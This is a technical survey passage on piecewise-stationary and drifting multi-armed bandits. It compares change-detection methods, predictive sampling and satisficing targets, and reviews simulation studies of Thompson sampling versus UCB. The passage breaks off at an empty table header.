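Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs*, used $\alpha_0=0.05$ and also tried turning forced exploration off. Over ten million rounds with about 126 switches, regret averaged 20,729 with forced exploration and 22,260 without it. They took this as support for keeping forced exploration, but the difference is smaller than its standard error because they ran only 20 simulations and the results varied widely. The number of detections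 was also almost the same, at 121.8 with forced exploration and 120.9 without it.

The theoretical case is stronger, because a better test can't make up for missing pulls. Zhang showed that the lower bound of order T/log T for methods with logarithmic stationary regret applies even when rewards have no noise.

Forced exploration is unnecessary if every change shows up in arms the player pulls anyway. Mukherjee and Maillard (2019) dropped it for problems where all arms change together, since a player who detects a change on the favoured arm can restart the rest. Seznec and others (2020) also dropped it for arms whose means can only fall.

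Another way to save pulls is to explore less as a stretch goes on. *Diminishing Exploration* (2024) does this, and *A Modularized Framework for Piecewise-Stationary Restless Bandits*, by Li, Lin and colleagues, extends the method to arms whose rewards follow a Markov chain. The method can work without knowing the number of switches. If the forced rate n rounds after a restart is $1/\sqrt n$, a stretch of L rounds contains about $2\sqrt L$ forced pulls. Over S stretches the total is at most $2\sqrt{ST}$, which already grows with S at the right rate. However, a change in a neglected arm takes longer to detect if it happens late in a long stretch.

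### Regret bounds and what they assume

Huang and colleagues separated the regret of such methods into parts, so that a player can combine any suitable bandit method with any suitable test. Let C be the largest possible loss in a round, $R_B(n)$ the bandit method's worst-case regret over n rounds with fixed means, $\delta_F$ and $\delta_D$ the probabilities of a false alarm and a late detection, and $d_k$ the allowed delay after switch k. Then

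$$R_T\le CTK(\Upsilon_T+1)\delta_F+CT\Upsilon_T\delta_D+(\Upsilon_T+1)R_B\!\left(\tfrac{T}{\Upsilon_T+1}\right)+C\sum_k d_k+C\big[\alpha T+(\Upsilon_T+1)K\big].$$

The terms cover, in order, false alarms, late detections, learning within each stretch, delays, and forced exploration. In the proof, any false alarm or late detection counts as T rounds of loss, so both probabilities must be smaller than 1/T. The third term holds only if the bandit method ignores the rewards from forced pulls, although the test for a switch may use every reward.

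With the rising rate $\alpha_k$, the total is of order $\sqrt{K\Upsilon_T T\ln T}$. Huang and colleagues also proved that no method can guarantee less than order $\sqrt{K\Upsilon_T T}$, so the two bounds differ only by a factor of order $\sqrt{\ln T}$.

The methods differ in what the player must know to reach this rate:

- **M-UCB** needs the horizon, the number of switches and a lower limit on the size of the changes. For changes of at least 0.5 with two arms and 10,000 rounds, the recommended window is about 920 rewards from a single arm.
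- **CUSUM-UCB** needs similar knowledge, and its theorem covers only Bernoulli rewards. Besson and colleagues found mistakes in the proof, which applies Hoeffding's inequality to a random number of rewards.
- **GLR-klUCB** and the modular methods need only the horizon, but their bounds assume that switches are far enough apart for the player to detect each one before the next.

The last assumption is very restrictive. With three arms and four evenly spaced switches, the first of which changes a mean by 0.3, GLR-klUCB's theorem applies only to games of more than about 42 million rounds. The method worked well in experiments with much shorter games, so the evidence for using it is mostly experimental.

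Not knowing the switch times increases the worst-case loss even when the player only needs arms that meet a fixed target. Zhang, Zhu and Xie (2026), in *On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization*, counted a loss only when the pulled arm's mean was below the target, and assumed that some arm always exceeded it. If the means never change, the total loss can stay bounded however long the game lasts. A player who knew the switch times could restart at each one and keep the loss proportional to the number of stretches with fixed means. With even one switch at an unknown time, the best achievable worst-case loss grows like log T.

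### When the number and size of changes are unknown

AdSwitch, which Auer and others proposed in 2019, reaches regret of order $\sqrt{K\Upsilon_T T\ln T}$ without knowing the number of switches or requiring large or widely spaced changes. As Besson and colleagues describe it, the player drops arms that look clearly worse and restarts everything after detecting a change. The player also occasionally checks a dropped arm, and does so more often as the number of detected changes grows. For each check, the player picks a size of change Δ at random, choosing larger sizes more often, and pulls the arm about $1/\Delta^2$ times in a row. Up to a constant, checking for a change of 0.4 takes around 6 pulls, and checking for one of 0.1 takes around 100. Because each check collects its rewards in one block, it can succeed even if the player has missed earlier switches.

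The algorithm with this guarantee needs a number of operations that grows like $KT^4$, compared with $KT^2$ for GLR-klUCB, so Besson and colleagues could run only a simplified version, for 5,000 rounds. On both of their test problems, this version had several times the regret of KL-UCB, which does not test for changes.

AdSwitch's bound still counts every switch, including those that don't change which arm is best. In *Tracking Most Significant Arm Switches in Bandits*, Suk and Kpotufe (2022) replaced this count with the number of significant shifts. Roughly, a significant shift has happened once each arm has lost more against the best arm, over some interval since the last significant shift, than a player would lose anyway while learning. If the best arm gets worse but stays best, or another arm leads only briefly, no restart is needed. Their method adapts to the number of significant shifts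 without being given it, and there can be far fewer significant shifts than switches.

Such a guarantee may have little bearing on games of practical length. Wei and Luo's MASTER (2021) is a general procedure that also needs no knowledge of the changes, but Huang and colleagues report that its test can't raise an alarm in a game of fewer than 143 billion rounds.

### The cost of a false alarm and of a missed switch

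After a false alarm and a global restart, a UCB player has to relearn every arm. In the analysis by Liu and colleagues, each false alarm adds $4\ln T/\Delta^2+\pi^2/3$ to the upper bound on pulls of an inferior arm, or 413 for a gap of 0.3 and T = 10,000. Each round of delay in detecting a real switch adds one. KL-UCB would need only about 50 pulls to relearn that B is worse.

Experiments suggest that missed switches increase regret more than unnecessary restarts do. Besson and colleagues tested a problem with four switches over 100,000 rounds, where every arm changed at each switch. A version of CUSUM-UCB adapted to use the KL-UCB index restarted 38.5 times on average and had a regret of 1,270, compared with 989 for GLR-klUCB, which restarted exactly four times. A version of M-UCB that never restarted had a regret of 9,674, while KL-UCB with no test for switches had 2,425. M-UCB may have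 done worse because its forced pulls before a switch add old rewards to every arm's average, and without a restart the player never discards them.

A missed switch rarely ruins the rest of the game, although the proofs assume it does. Huang and colleagues found that when switches were about 1,000 rounds apart or more, a player who missed one typically missed two or three in a row before detecting another. When switches were 32 rounds apart on average, the tests detected at most 6% of them, yet most of the combined methods still had less regret than UCB without a test.

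Some switches remain undetectable no matter how long the player waits. As new rewards accumulate, the pooled average approaches the new mean, and the likelihood-ratio statistic for a split at the switch levels off at the number of old rewards times the divergence between the two means. If A's mean fell from 0.6 to 0.4 after 100 pulls, that limit would be 8.1, below the threshold of 11.7. But when there are few old rewards, new ones soon outweigh them, so missing such a switch usually does limited harm.

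Change-Point Thompson Sampling has no alarm, which Mellor and Shapiro count as an advantage. Suppose A's ten failures were bad luck. With a mean of 0.6, a run that long happens about 0.6 times on average in 10,000 pulls. The failures lower the weight on "no switch" to 20%, but the algorithm keeps the old record, so two successes on A would raise the weight back to 73%. A UCB player that restarts loses its old record and can't return to it.

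The soft method spreads its losses over the whole game instead. It pulls each arm with probability at least h/K, so with h = 0.01, two arms and a gap of 0.3, it loses at least 15 in expected reward over 10,000 rounds, even if nothing ever switches. The assumed switching rate h also works much like the threshold of a test. With h = 0.0001 instead of 0.01, the weight on "no switch" would fall below one half after fifteen failures instead of eight, and fifteen is also the number for the likelihood ratio test.

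### Permission to forget

*When May a Bandit Leave Its Anchor?* (Gulati, Wang and Au, 2026) combines a hard test with a gradual response. The player starts with optimistic Thompson sampling on the full history, called the anchor. For each arm, the player also keeps a discounted posterior with a memory of about 200 rounds, but can use it only after the arm's rewards provide enough evidence of a change.

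The evidence comes from comparing two models of the arm's rewards. Let m be the probability of a block of rewards under a uniform prior, so that a block with S successes and F failures has $m=\mathcal B(S+1,F+1)$, where $\mathcal B$ is the beta function. For a possible change at the arm's pull s, the evidence after n pulls is

$$L_n^{(s)}=\frac{m(X_{1:s-1})\,m(X_{s:n})}{m(X_{1:n})}.$$

To save computation, the player considers only pulls 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 9, 12 and so on, each about 25% later than the last. The jth of these has weight 1/(j(j+1)), and the total evidence $E_n$ is the weighted average of the ratios. Ratios for pulls not yet reached count as 1.

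If the arm's mean never changes and came from the uniform prior, the expected value of $E_n$ stays at 1, so, as in the martingale argument for KL-UCB, the chance that $E_n$ ever reaches x is at most 1/x. Gulati and colleagues set the threshold at K/0.05, or 40 for two arms, so the chance that any arm ever reaches it is at most 5%. Until an arm reaches it, the player makes the same choices as under the anchor, so the chance of ever departing from the anchor is also at most 5%.

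In the running example, if A's successes were spread evenly over its first 100 pulls, reaching 40 would take about 24 failures in a row. The likelihood ratio test with the recommended threshold needed only 15, but it has no proven limit on false alarms.

Once an arm is permitted to use the discounted posterior, it keeps that permission, but the weight on that posterior can fall again. The weight depends on a relevance score between 0 and 1, which measures how far the arm's recent rewards still differ from the full-history prediction. Even a score of 0.1, which indicates mild disagreement, gives the discounted posterior about half the weight.

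In 1,820 simulated problems with fixed means, only one arm ever received permission. Average regret per round was 0.0116, the same as for the anchor, compared with 0.0294 for a version that needed no permission. When means changed, requiring permission reduced regret from 0.0540 to 0.0390 across 16,380 simulated problems chosen in advance, but increased it from 0.1414 to 0.1530 in 4,500 runs on patterns taken from earlier papers. The requirement delays both useful and harmful forgetting, so its value depends on how often the means change.

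The 5% limit is an average over means drawn from the uniform prior and doesn't hold for every fixed set of means. Gulati and colleagues proved no regret bound for changing means. Their method also doesn't force exploration, so if the anchor has almost stopped pulling an arm that then improves, the player may never collect the rewards needed to permit a departure.

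## When the information gained will soon expire

Suppose arm A always has a mean reward of 0.6, while arm B gets a new mean every round, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The player knows this, and pulling B reveals its current mean. That mean no longer applies in the next round, so the player can never use what they learn. B's expected reward is 0.5, so the best strategy is to pull A every time.

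Thompson sampling draws a value for B and pulls B whenever that value exceeds 0.6, which happens in 40% of rounds. Each pull of B loses 0.1 on average compared with pulling A, so the player loses an average of 0.04 per round. An optimistic player who uses the 95% quantile gives B an index of 0.95, so they pull B in every round and lose an average of 0.1 per round.

*Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling* (Liu, Kuang and Van Roy, 2022) attributes this failure to Thompson sampling not accounting for how long information stays useful. In the paper's first example, heads pays $1 on either of two coins. The first coin lands heads 99% of the time. The second always lands heads or always lands tails, with equal probability, and each round it has a 99% chance of being replaced by a new coin drawn the same way. Thompson sampling earns at most 75 cents per round on average, while always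 tossing the first coin earns 99 cents.

More coins make the problem worse. Suppose only 1% of replaceable coins always land heads. With 500 of them, the player draws a value of 1 for at least one in more than 99% of rounds, so they almost never toss the good coin. Liu and colleagues show that with enough coins Thompson sampling earns at most 2 cents per round. Discounted, windowed and change-point versions have the same weakness because they change how the player estimates the current means but not how the player explores given those estimates.

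### Predictive sampling

Liu and colleagues propose a method called predictive sampling, which keeps the random draw but changes what the player draws. Each round has three steps:

1. Draw a complete sequence of future rewards for every arm from the posterior, starting with the next round.
2. Calculate each arm's expected reward in the current round, given the record so far and treating the drawn rewards as if they were real observations.
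3. Pull the arm with the highest expected reward.

In the opening example, B's future rewards carry no information about its current mean, so B's expected reward stays at 0.5 whatever the player draws, and the player always pulls A. If B's mean never changed, an endless sequence of future rewards would reveal it exactly, and the second step would give an ordinary posterior draw. Liu and colleagues proved that predictive sampling and Thompson sampling are the same policy when rewards are stationary.

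For means that drift, they derived how much the draws shrink. In their model, each arm's mean follows

$$\theta_{t+1}=(1-\varphi)c+\varphi\,\theta_t+W_{t+1},$$

where c is the long-run average, W is normal noise, and φ sets how long information lasts, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (for ever). Both methods draw from a normal distribution with the same mean. If its variance is $\sigma_t^2$ under Thompson sampling, under predictive sampling it is

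$$\sigma_t^2\cdot\frac{\varphi^2\sigma_t^2}{\varphi^2\sigma_t^2+x^*},$$

where $x^*$ is a constant that depends on φ and the amounts of noise. Suppose the long-run variance of the mean and the variance of the reward noise are both 1. For an arm the player has long neglected, the standard deviation of the draws is then 1 under Thompson sampling. Under predictive sampling it is 0.75 for φ = 0.9 and only 0.07 for φ = 0.1. The player can draw from this distribution directly, without simulating any future rewards.

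### The regret bound and the simulations

Liu and colleagues compare the player with someone who sees all future rewards from the next round onwards and pulls the arm with the highest expected reward given those. They call the difference foresight regret. It is never larger than dynamic regret, so a bound on it doesn't limit dynamic regret. For K arms with rewards of 0 or 1, they proved that predictive sampling satisfies

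$$\text{foresight regret}\le\sqrt{\frac{KT}{2}\sum_{t=1}^{T}G_t},$$

where $G_t$ is the information, in bits, that the rewards of all arms in round t add about later rewards, beyond what earlier rewards already gave. With fixed means drawn from a finite set, the sum of the $G_t$ is bounded and regret grows like $\sqrt T$. If every mean is new in every round, $G_t$ is zero and so is the bound. Between these extremes $G_t$ usually stays positive, and the bound grows in proportion to T. Liu and colleagues also give a switching bandit on which every policy has regret of that order.

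The regret bound is tight only for very fast change. For example, suppose one coin lands heads 90% of the time, and a second always lands heads or always lands tails until it changes. If the second coin changes with probability 99% per round, the bound is about 0.009 per round. At 50%, the bound is 0.38, even though choosing coins at random gives a regret of at most 0.25. Liu and colleagues found that the bound proves an advantage over random choice only when the probability of change is above 78%, and over Thompson sampling only when it is above 85%.

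Their simulations cover slower change, using two arms with drifting means. They set φ to 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5 for one arm and to values from 0.1 to 0.9 for the other. Over 1,000 rounds, predictive sampling earned more than Thompson sampling in every combination. With φ at 0.1 and 0.9, it was also ahead throughout the first 200 rounds, so its advantage did not depend on playing many rounds.

Two further tests ran for 2,000 rounds with rewards limited to between 0 and 1. In one, both arms had a long-run average of 0.5 and φ = 0.85. In the other, one arm had an average of 0.65 and φ = 0.1, and the other had an average of 0.55 and φ = 0.99. In both tests, predictive sampling earned more than discounted UCB, sliding-window UCB, full-history Thompson sampling and Rexp3, which restarts EXP3 periodically.

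This comparison favours predictive sampling because the player using it knew how the means drifted, while the UCB methods used Garivier and Moulines's formulas for abrupt switches. If every small drift counts as a switch, those formulas give a window of about 5.5 rounds and a discount factor of 0.75. For the arm with φ = 0.99, the correlation between the current mean and past means takes about 70 rounds to halve, so these settings discard most of the useful data.

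### How fast the means must change

The opening example can show when expiring information starts to matter. Let B keep its mean from one round to the next with probability 1 − h and otherwise get a new one. If the player has long neglected B, checking it loses 0.1 on average. With probability 0.4 the check reveals that B is better than A, by 0.2 on average, and B then keeps that mean for (1 − h)/h further rounds on average. The information is therefore worth

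$$0.4\times0.2\times\frac{1-h}{h}=0.08\cdot\frac{1-h}{h},$$

which exceeds 0.1 only if h is below 4/9, or about 44%.

The next table gives the long-run average reward per round, minus the 0.6 from always pulling A. A player who always knew both means would gain 0.08.

| Switching rate of B | Thompson sampling | 95% quantile |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | +0.065 | +0.064 |
| 10% | +0.030 | −0.014 |
| 25% | about 0 | −0.100 |
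| 50% | −0.026 | −0.100 |
| 100% | −0.040 | −0.100 |

Thompson sampling pulls B in 40% of rounds at every switching rate, because B is the better arm 40% of the time. Faster switching only makes it harder to pull B in the right rounds. Up to a switching rate of about 25%, the player still does better than by always pulling A, so in this example the criticism is weak at the rates of 1% or less used in most of the earlier examples. If rewards could only be 0 or 1, a single pull would reveal less, and this 25% limit would be lower.

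The limit also depends on how much the player can gain. In the game with 500 coins, checking a coin loses 0.98 on average, and finding a good one gains only 0.01 per round over the first coin. Since only 1% of the coins are good, checking is worthwhile only if a coin stays unchanged for more than about 9,800 rounds.

Predictive sampling doesn't compare these amounts either. If each coin changed once in 1,000 rounds, a drawn future in which a coin next lands heads would put its expected reward above 0.99, and the player would toss a long-neglected coin as readily as under Thompson sampling. In the example with A and B, if the player draws x as B's mean in the next round, B's expected reward now is (1 − h)x + h/2. The chance that this exceeds 0.6 is

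$$\frac12-\frac{0.1}{1-h},$$

or zero once h reaches 80%. At h = 50%, the player would still pull a long-neglected B with probability 30%, although each check then loses 0.02 more than the information is worth. Liu and colleagues themselves give a case with noiseless rewards in which predictive sampling explores just as Thompson sampling does in most rounds, however soon the information expires.

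Whether fast switching hurts optimism more than Thompson sampling depends on the quantile. With the 95% quantile, the player does worse than always pulling A once the switching rate passes about 6.5%, and above 12.5% they pull B in every round. With the 75% quantile, they would still gain 0.011 per round at a rate of 25%, where Thompson sampling only breaks even. With the 500 coins, optimism at the 95% quantile does better than Thompson sampling. Each coin has only about a 1% chance of being good, so its 95% quantile is 0 and the player always tosses the first coin. With a 99.5% quantile, they would never toss it. Liu and colleagues suggest a UCB method whose bonus for each arm depends on how long information about that arm lasts, but do not develop one.

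These calculations all assume that the player knows the switching rate and the distribution of new means. Liu and colleagues make a similar assumption for predictive sampling, and suggest estimating the parameters from past data or training a neural network to predict future rewards. When change is extremely fast, a player without this knowledge can do better. If B's mean changes every round, its rewards look exactly like those of an arm with a fixed mean of 0.5, so a player using UCB1 or ordinary Thompson sampling gradually learns to pull A. Sliding-window UCB with a window of 430 rounds and ξ = 1/2 would pull B about 19% of the time and lose 0.019 per round, less than half the loss of Thompson sampling with the correct model. A player with the correct model loses more because they keep pulling B in pursuit of its current mean, which they can never exploit.

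### How often the best arm changes

The switching rate of the means is only a rough guide to how hard a problem is. Min and Russo (2023), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning*, instead measure how unpredictably the identity of the best arm changes. Let $\bar H$ be the entropy of the whole sequence of best arms, divided by the number of rounds. Entropy measures uncertainty, so $\bar H$ is low if the best arm rarely changes or changes in a predictable way. They proved that Thompson sampling with a correct model satisfies

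$$\text{dynamic regret per round}\le\sigma\sqrt{2K\bar H},$$

where σ measures the spread of the rewards and is at most 1/2 for rewards between 0 and 1.

The proof bounds regret in terms of the information the player gains. Under Thompson sampling, the square of the expected regret in a round is at most $2\sigma^2K$ times the information that the round gives about the best arm. The total information the player gains can't exceed the entropy of the sequence. The regret this total allows is largest when the information is spread evenly over the rounds, and that case gives the bound.

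If the best arm changes with probability δ in each round, and every other arm is equally likely to replace it, then

$$\bar H\approx\delta\left(1+\ln\frac{K-1}{\delta}\right).$$

For two arms with rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is 0.24 per round at δ = 1% and 0.09 at δ = 0.1%. These are large losses, so the bound is more useful for its growth rate, which is roughly $\sqrt{K\delta}$. Min and Russo proved that on some problems no method can improve on that rate by more than logarithmic factors.

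Changes in the rewards matter only when they change which arm is best. On a news site with 25 article slots, where each article stays for 1,000 rounds on average, some article changes about every 40 rounds, but the best slot changes only about every 540. Min and Russo also simulated two arms, each with a mean reward that was the sum of a component shared by both arms and a component of its own. In one run of 1,000 rounds, the shared component made both arms' rewards swing widely, but the best arm changed only five times. Over 1,000 runs per setting, regret depended almost entirely on how fast the separate components moved. Thompson sampling, which had full knowledge of the dynamics, had less regret than sliding-window Thompson sampling and sliding-window UCB in every setting. The simulations did not include predictive sampling.

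In the opening example, the best arm is A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, independently in each round. The bound is 0.82, which is useless because Thompson sampling's actual dynamic regret is 0.12. Always pulling A has a dynamic regret of 0.08, so most of the 0.12 is unavoidable.

### A less demanding target

When the best arm changes too fast to follow, Min and Russo let the player aim at an easier sequence of arms. They call this satisficing, Herbert Simon's term for accepting a good enough option. The player pulls each arm with the posterior probability that it is the current arm in the target sequence. Their examples of targets include:

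- **Few switches.** The best sequence that changes arm no more than a set number of times.
- **Tolerated losses.** A sequence that stays with one arm until its mean is more than D below the best, then moves to the best arm.
- **Limited information.** The arm that looks best given only part of the truth, such as each arm's long-run average.

With the last target, the player in the opening example compares 0.6 with 0.5 and always pulls A. This target never changes and the player has nothing to learn about it, so the player has no regret relative to it.

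The regret bound has the same form as before, except that the information needed to follow the target replaces the entropy of the best-arm sequence. Dynamic regret is then at most the target's own shortfall plus the regret from learning it. A larger D increases the shortfall but reduces the regret from learning, so it suits arms that keep overtaking each other by small amounts. The theory doesn't cover predictive sampling, because its target depends on the player's own record.

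### Good enough reward at an unknown switch time

A fixed reward target is another way to ask for less. Zhang and colleagues, who count only shortfalls below a target S, proved their log T lower bound with two arms whose means, S + Δ and S − Δ, exchange places at each switch. With L stretches of fixed means, every method can lose an amount of order

$$\frac{L}{\Delta}\ln\frac{\Delta^2T}{L}.$$

To avoid the bad arm, the player has to work out when each switch happened. If a switch could have happened at any of n well-separated times, this takes information of order ln n. A pull gives at most $4\Delta^2$ times the probability that the pulled arm is the bad one, so the player learns very little from an arm that is almost certainly good and needs about $\ln n/\Delta^2$ bad pulls to gather the information.

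Zhang and colleagues also give a method that achieves this growth rate. The player tries the arms in turn and averages each arm's last 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on rewards. When one of these averages is clearly above S, the player stays with that arm until one of its averages is clearly below S. With two arms and T = 10,000, the player would need about 1,000 pulls to abandon an arm that had fallen to 0.3 below S, losing about 300. A rare switch still does modest harm in the long run, since log T grows far more slowly than the $\sqrt T$ of dynamic regret.

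If one arm stays above the target S throughout and no arm ever falls from above S to below it, a simple rule keeps the loss bounded. The rule pulls the arm with the highest average reward if that average is at least S, and otherwise picks an arm at random. The bound doesn't depend on the length of the game or the number of switches. Old rewards do little harm under these conditions because an arm that was once good enough remains so.

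## What direct comparisons under switching rewards found

The regret bounds for switching bandits are too loose to show whether Thompson sampling or optimism has lower regret over a realistic number of rounds, so the evidence has to come from simulations. The simulations disagree about which method does better. Most of them compared algorithms that differed both in how they forgot old rewards and in how they chose an arm, which makes it hard to tell which difference produced the result.

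### Change-Point Thompson Sampling against UCB

Mellor and Shapiro compared Change-Point Thompson Sampling, which draws a possible time for the last switch along with the means, with discounted and full-history UCB. They ran each method 100 times, for a million rounds each time. In one test all arms switched together at a rate of 0.0001 per round, or about 100 times per run, and in another each arm switched separately. The table gives the results in thousands, and lower is better.

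| Method | All arms switch together | Each arm switches separately |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson, global model, fixed switching rate | 5.9 | 13.8 |
| Thompson, global model, learned rate | 6.7 | 13.8 |
| Thompson, per-arm model, fixed switching rate | 12.1 | 13.0 |
| Thompson, per-arm model, learned rates | 29.4 | 30.8 |
| Discounted UCB | 15.5 | 16.8 |
| Full-history UCB | 178.3 | 175.1 |
| Random choice | 333.1 | 336.4 |

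The paper labels these figures as numbers of mistakes, meaning pulls of an arm that was not the best, but they are too low for that. Over a million rounds, random choice would make about 500 thousand mistakes with two arms, and more with more arms. The figures fit lost reward with five arms. The best of five uniform means averages 5/6 and a random arm 1/2, so random choice would lose about 333 thousand. If the figures are lost reward, the global Thompson version lost about 59 per switch, discounted UCB 155 and full-history UCB almost 1,800.

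Mellor and Shapiro tuned the parameters on an earlier competition, the PASCAL challenge, and kept them for the other tests. The basic Thompson versions took their switching rate from that tuning, while the other versions learned it from the rewards. Learning a single rate for all arms added little regret, but learning a separate rate for each arm more than doubled the regret.

Performance depended heavily on the assumptions about switching, and in each test the version whose model matched the problem did best. Updating only the pulled arm made results much worse, raising the global version's figure from 5.9 to 30.5 in the first test and the per-arm version's from 13.0 to 67.1 in the second. Because of these differences, some Thompson versions did better than discounted UCB and some did worse, even though they all chose arms in the same way.

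In a third test, every mean drifted by around 0.1 per round. The best Thompson version scored 94.8, against 162.4 for discounted UCB and 194.5 for full-history UCB. The Thompson version learned a separate rate for each arm and updated only the pulled arm. Both features had increased regret in the switching tests.

### The PASCAL challenge and real data

The 2006 PASCAL challenge simulated a website choosing content for its visitors, with six reward patterns, most of them periodic. Discounted UCB made 35,700 mistakes in total, compared with 39,600 for the per-arm version of Thompson sampling and 67,200 for the global version. Thomas Jaksch had entered this form of discounted UCB in the competition, so it was well suited to these patterns.

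The totals do not show how much results differed between patterns. The per-arm Thompson version beat discounted UCB on three of the six patterns and lost on the other three. When the means stayed constant, discounted UCB made 5.5 thousand mistakes and the global Thompson version only 0.6 thousand. Across all six patterns, updating only the pulled arm cut the global version's total to 35.8 thousand. Adapt-EvE, the change-detecting method with which Hartland and colleagues won the competition, had 34.7 thousand. Mellor and Shapiro took that figure from the original publication because they could not reproduce the method's performance.

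A test on real data used click records from Yahoo's front page, with five articles as the arms. Random choice was wrong 80% of the time, compared with 49% for the global Thompson version, 52% for the per-arm version, 53% for full-history UCB and 57% for discounted UCB. The best variant, at 44%, beat full-history UCB by about 1.6 standard errors, which is only weak evidence of a real difference.

The results on currency data look more decisive, but the task favours a very short memory. The player predicted whether an exchange rate would be higher or lower after 100 time steps of two minutes each. The best Thompson version made 348 thousand errors, against 606 thousand for discounted UCB and 623 thousand for random guessing. Successive predictions share 99 of their 100 steps, so the right answer usually stays the same from one round to the next. The discount factor tuned on the PASCAL challenge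 probably discounted old rewards too slowly for this task. Mellor and Shapiro say that the scenario is not realistic, so the result is poor evidence about trading.

### The same beliefs with different choice rules

In *An empirical evaluation of active inference in multi-armed bandits*, Marković, Stojić and colleagues kept the learning rule fixed and changed only how the player chose an arm. They compared Bayes-UCB, using the quantile 1 − 1/t, with optimistic Thompson sampling, in which no arm's draw can fall below its posterior mean. They gave every player the switching rate and ran each setting 1,000 times, with 5,000 rounds and a new switching schedule in each run.

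The tests used 10 to 80 arms and switching rates from 0.005 to 0.04. In the main test, one arm had a mean reward of 0.55, 0.6 or 0.7 and all others had 0.5. Each switch made a different arm the best. In another test, every switch gave all arms new means drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

After each reward, the player calculates the probability c that a switch has just happened. Let h be the switching rate, $p_{\text{new}}$ the probability of the observed reward after a switch, and $p_{\text{old}}$ its probability without one. Bayes' rule gives

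$$c=\frac{h\,p_{\text{new}}}{h\,p_{\text{new}}+(1-h)\,p_{\text{old}}}.$$

The equation in the paper has the ratio of the two probabilities upside down, presumably because of a misprint, so a surprising reward would make a switch seem less likely. The player then moves every arm's Beta parameters a fraction c of the way back to the uniform prior and adds the new reward to the pulled arm's parameters.

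With a switching rate of h = 0.01 and arm A's posterior at Beta(61, 41), a failure raises the probability of a switch, c, to 1.24%, and a success lowers it to 0.84%. A single success or failure is weak evidence, so c stays close to h and the rule works much like discounting by a factor of 1 − h. Its memory is about 200 rounds at the lowest switching rate and 25 at the highest.

Bayes-UCB had less regret than optimistic Thompson sampling in almost all the switching problems. Marković and colleagues suggest that this is because Bayes-UCB does better early on. In two earlier comparisons with fixed means, Bayes-UCB was ahead for about the first 1,000 rounds before Thompson sampling overtook it. The switching problems had a switch every 25 to 200 rounds, so they never reached that later stage.

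This explanation is plausible but untested. Bayes-UCB's quantile depends on the round number, so a switch does not fully return the method to its early behaviour. In round 5,000 the quantile is 99.98%, even if the last switch was ten rounds ago.

The result also depends on an approximation. Before each choice, the player should allow for a switch since the last reward, which makes the belief about each arm a mixture, with weight 1 − h on the current posterior and weight h on the uniform prior. The quantile of this mixture has no simple formula, so Marković and colleagues replaced the mixture with a single Beta distribution whose parameters are the weighted averages of those of the two distributions.

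The single Beta and the exact mixture can give very different upper bounds. Suppose arm B's posterior is Beta(7, 15), h = 0.01 and the player has reached round 1,000, where the index is the 99.9% quantile. The single Beta gives B an index of 0.64. The mixture gives it an index of 0.90, because the uniform part alone leaves a 0.1% chance that the mean is above 0.90. Arm A's index under the mixture would also be 0.90, so the player could hardly tell the arms apart. The approximation therefore probably helped Bayes-UCB, whose advantage may not carry over to a player who uses the exact mixture.

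A third method, based on a theory of behaviour from neuroscience called active inference, usually beat both. In its simplified form, the player pulls the arm with the highest value of

$$\hat\mu_i+\frac{1}{2(\alpha_i+\beta_i)},$$

where $\hat\mu_i$ is the posterior mean and $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ are the Beta parameters. The bonus is tiny for a familiar arm, but as the player forgets a neglected arm its index approaches 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. That is above all the means in the main test, so the player eventually returns to it.

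This simplified method had the least regret in every setting of the main test, though its lead shrank as the problems became harder. When switches redrew all the means, Bayes-UCB beat it in the easiest case, with 10 arms and a switching rate of 0.005. Marković and colleagues also gave active inference an advantage by choosing the weight on its bonus from results on similar switching problems, while using standard forms of the other two methods. With fixed means, active inference's regret eventually grew faster than logarithmically, because some players settled on the wrong arm.

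### Why the two studies favour different methods

Mellor and Shapiro varied both the exploration method and the way each player handled switches. Their Thompson players had a detailed model of when switches happen, while their UCB players had a discount factor or no forgetting. The results show that a good switching model can beat discounting, but they don't show that random draws beat upper bounds. Giving an optimistic player the run-length probabilities of Change-Point Thompson Sampling would have separated the two effects, but neither study did this.

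Marković and colleagues varied only the choice rule, but they tested a single simple model of change, and their rewards switched much more often than in Mellor and Shapiro's global test. That test averaged one switch per 10,000 rounds, which gave a player enough time to settle on the best arm and benefit from exploring less. With 80 arms and a switch every 25 rounds, a player cannot try every arm before the next switch.

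### Windowed and discounted versions

Three later studies gave both methods some way to forget old rewards. Qi and colleagues ran 100 simulations of 100,000 rounds with 5 to 30 arms. They divided each run into 5, 10 or 20 equal stretches and drew new mean rewards for the arms in each stretch. Discounted and windowed Thompson sampling performed almost equally well. With many arms, discounted UCB had nearly linear regret, while both Thompson methods still did well. CUSUM-UCB was also competitive.

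The form of the bonus explains much of discounted UCB's failure. With ten stretches, its recommended discount factor was 0.9975, a memory of 400 rounds. Divided among 30 arms, that is about 13 discounted pulls each, and the bonus in the simulations would then be

$$2\sqrt{\frac{\tfrac23\ln 400}{13.3}}\approx1.1.$$

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the bonus is larger than any difference between two arms. With five arms, the bonus would be about 0.45. Discounted Thompson sampling also had a shorter memory of 100 rounds, so the test did not isolate the effect of the choice rule. Bayes-UCB's good results with up to 80 arms suggest that having many arms is a problem for loose bounds rather than for optimism in general.

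Fiandri and colleagues' results also favoured Thompson sampling. In the 50,000-round test where full-history Thompson sampling failed to adapt to three switches, the windowed version performed best from soon after the first switch, beating sliding-window versions of UCB and KL-UCB. EXP3 with periodic restarts did badly, which they attribute to setting its parameters from theory rather than tuning them to the problem.

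They also varied the window length. For Bernoulli rewards, the recommended length of $4\sqrt{T\ln T}$, or about 2,900 rounds, gave the lowest regret of the settings tried. A window of 9 rounds made the player explore far too much. Even within Thompson sampling, the best length depends on the form of the posterior. The version with normal draws did best with a window of about 5,700 rounds, because its draws vary more and so take more data to settle down.

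Gulati and colleagues found the opposite ranking in 2026. They compared 17 methods on 4,500 matched runs. Half the runs had 4 arms and 2,500 rounds, and half had 32 arms and 20,000 rounds. The runs covered nine types of change, including global and per-arm switching, random breakpoints and smooth cycles. The table pairs the most similar versions of each method and gives average regret per round.

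| How the player forgets | UCB, 4 arms | Thompson, 4 arms | UCB, 32 arms | Thompson, 32 arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
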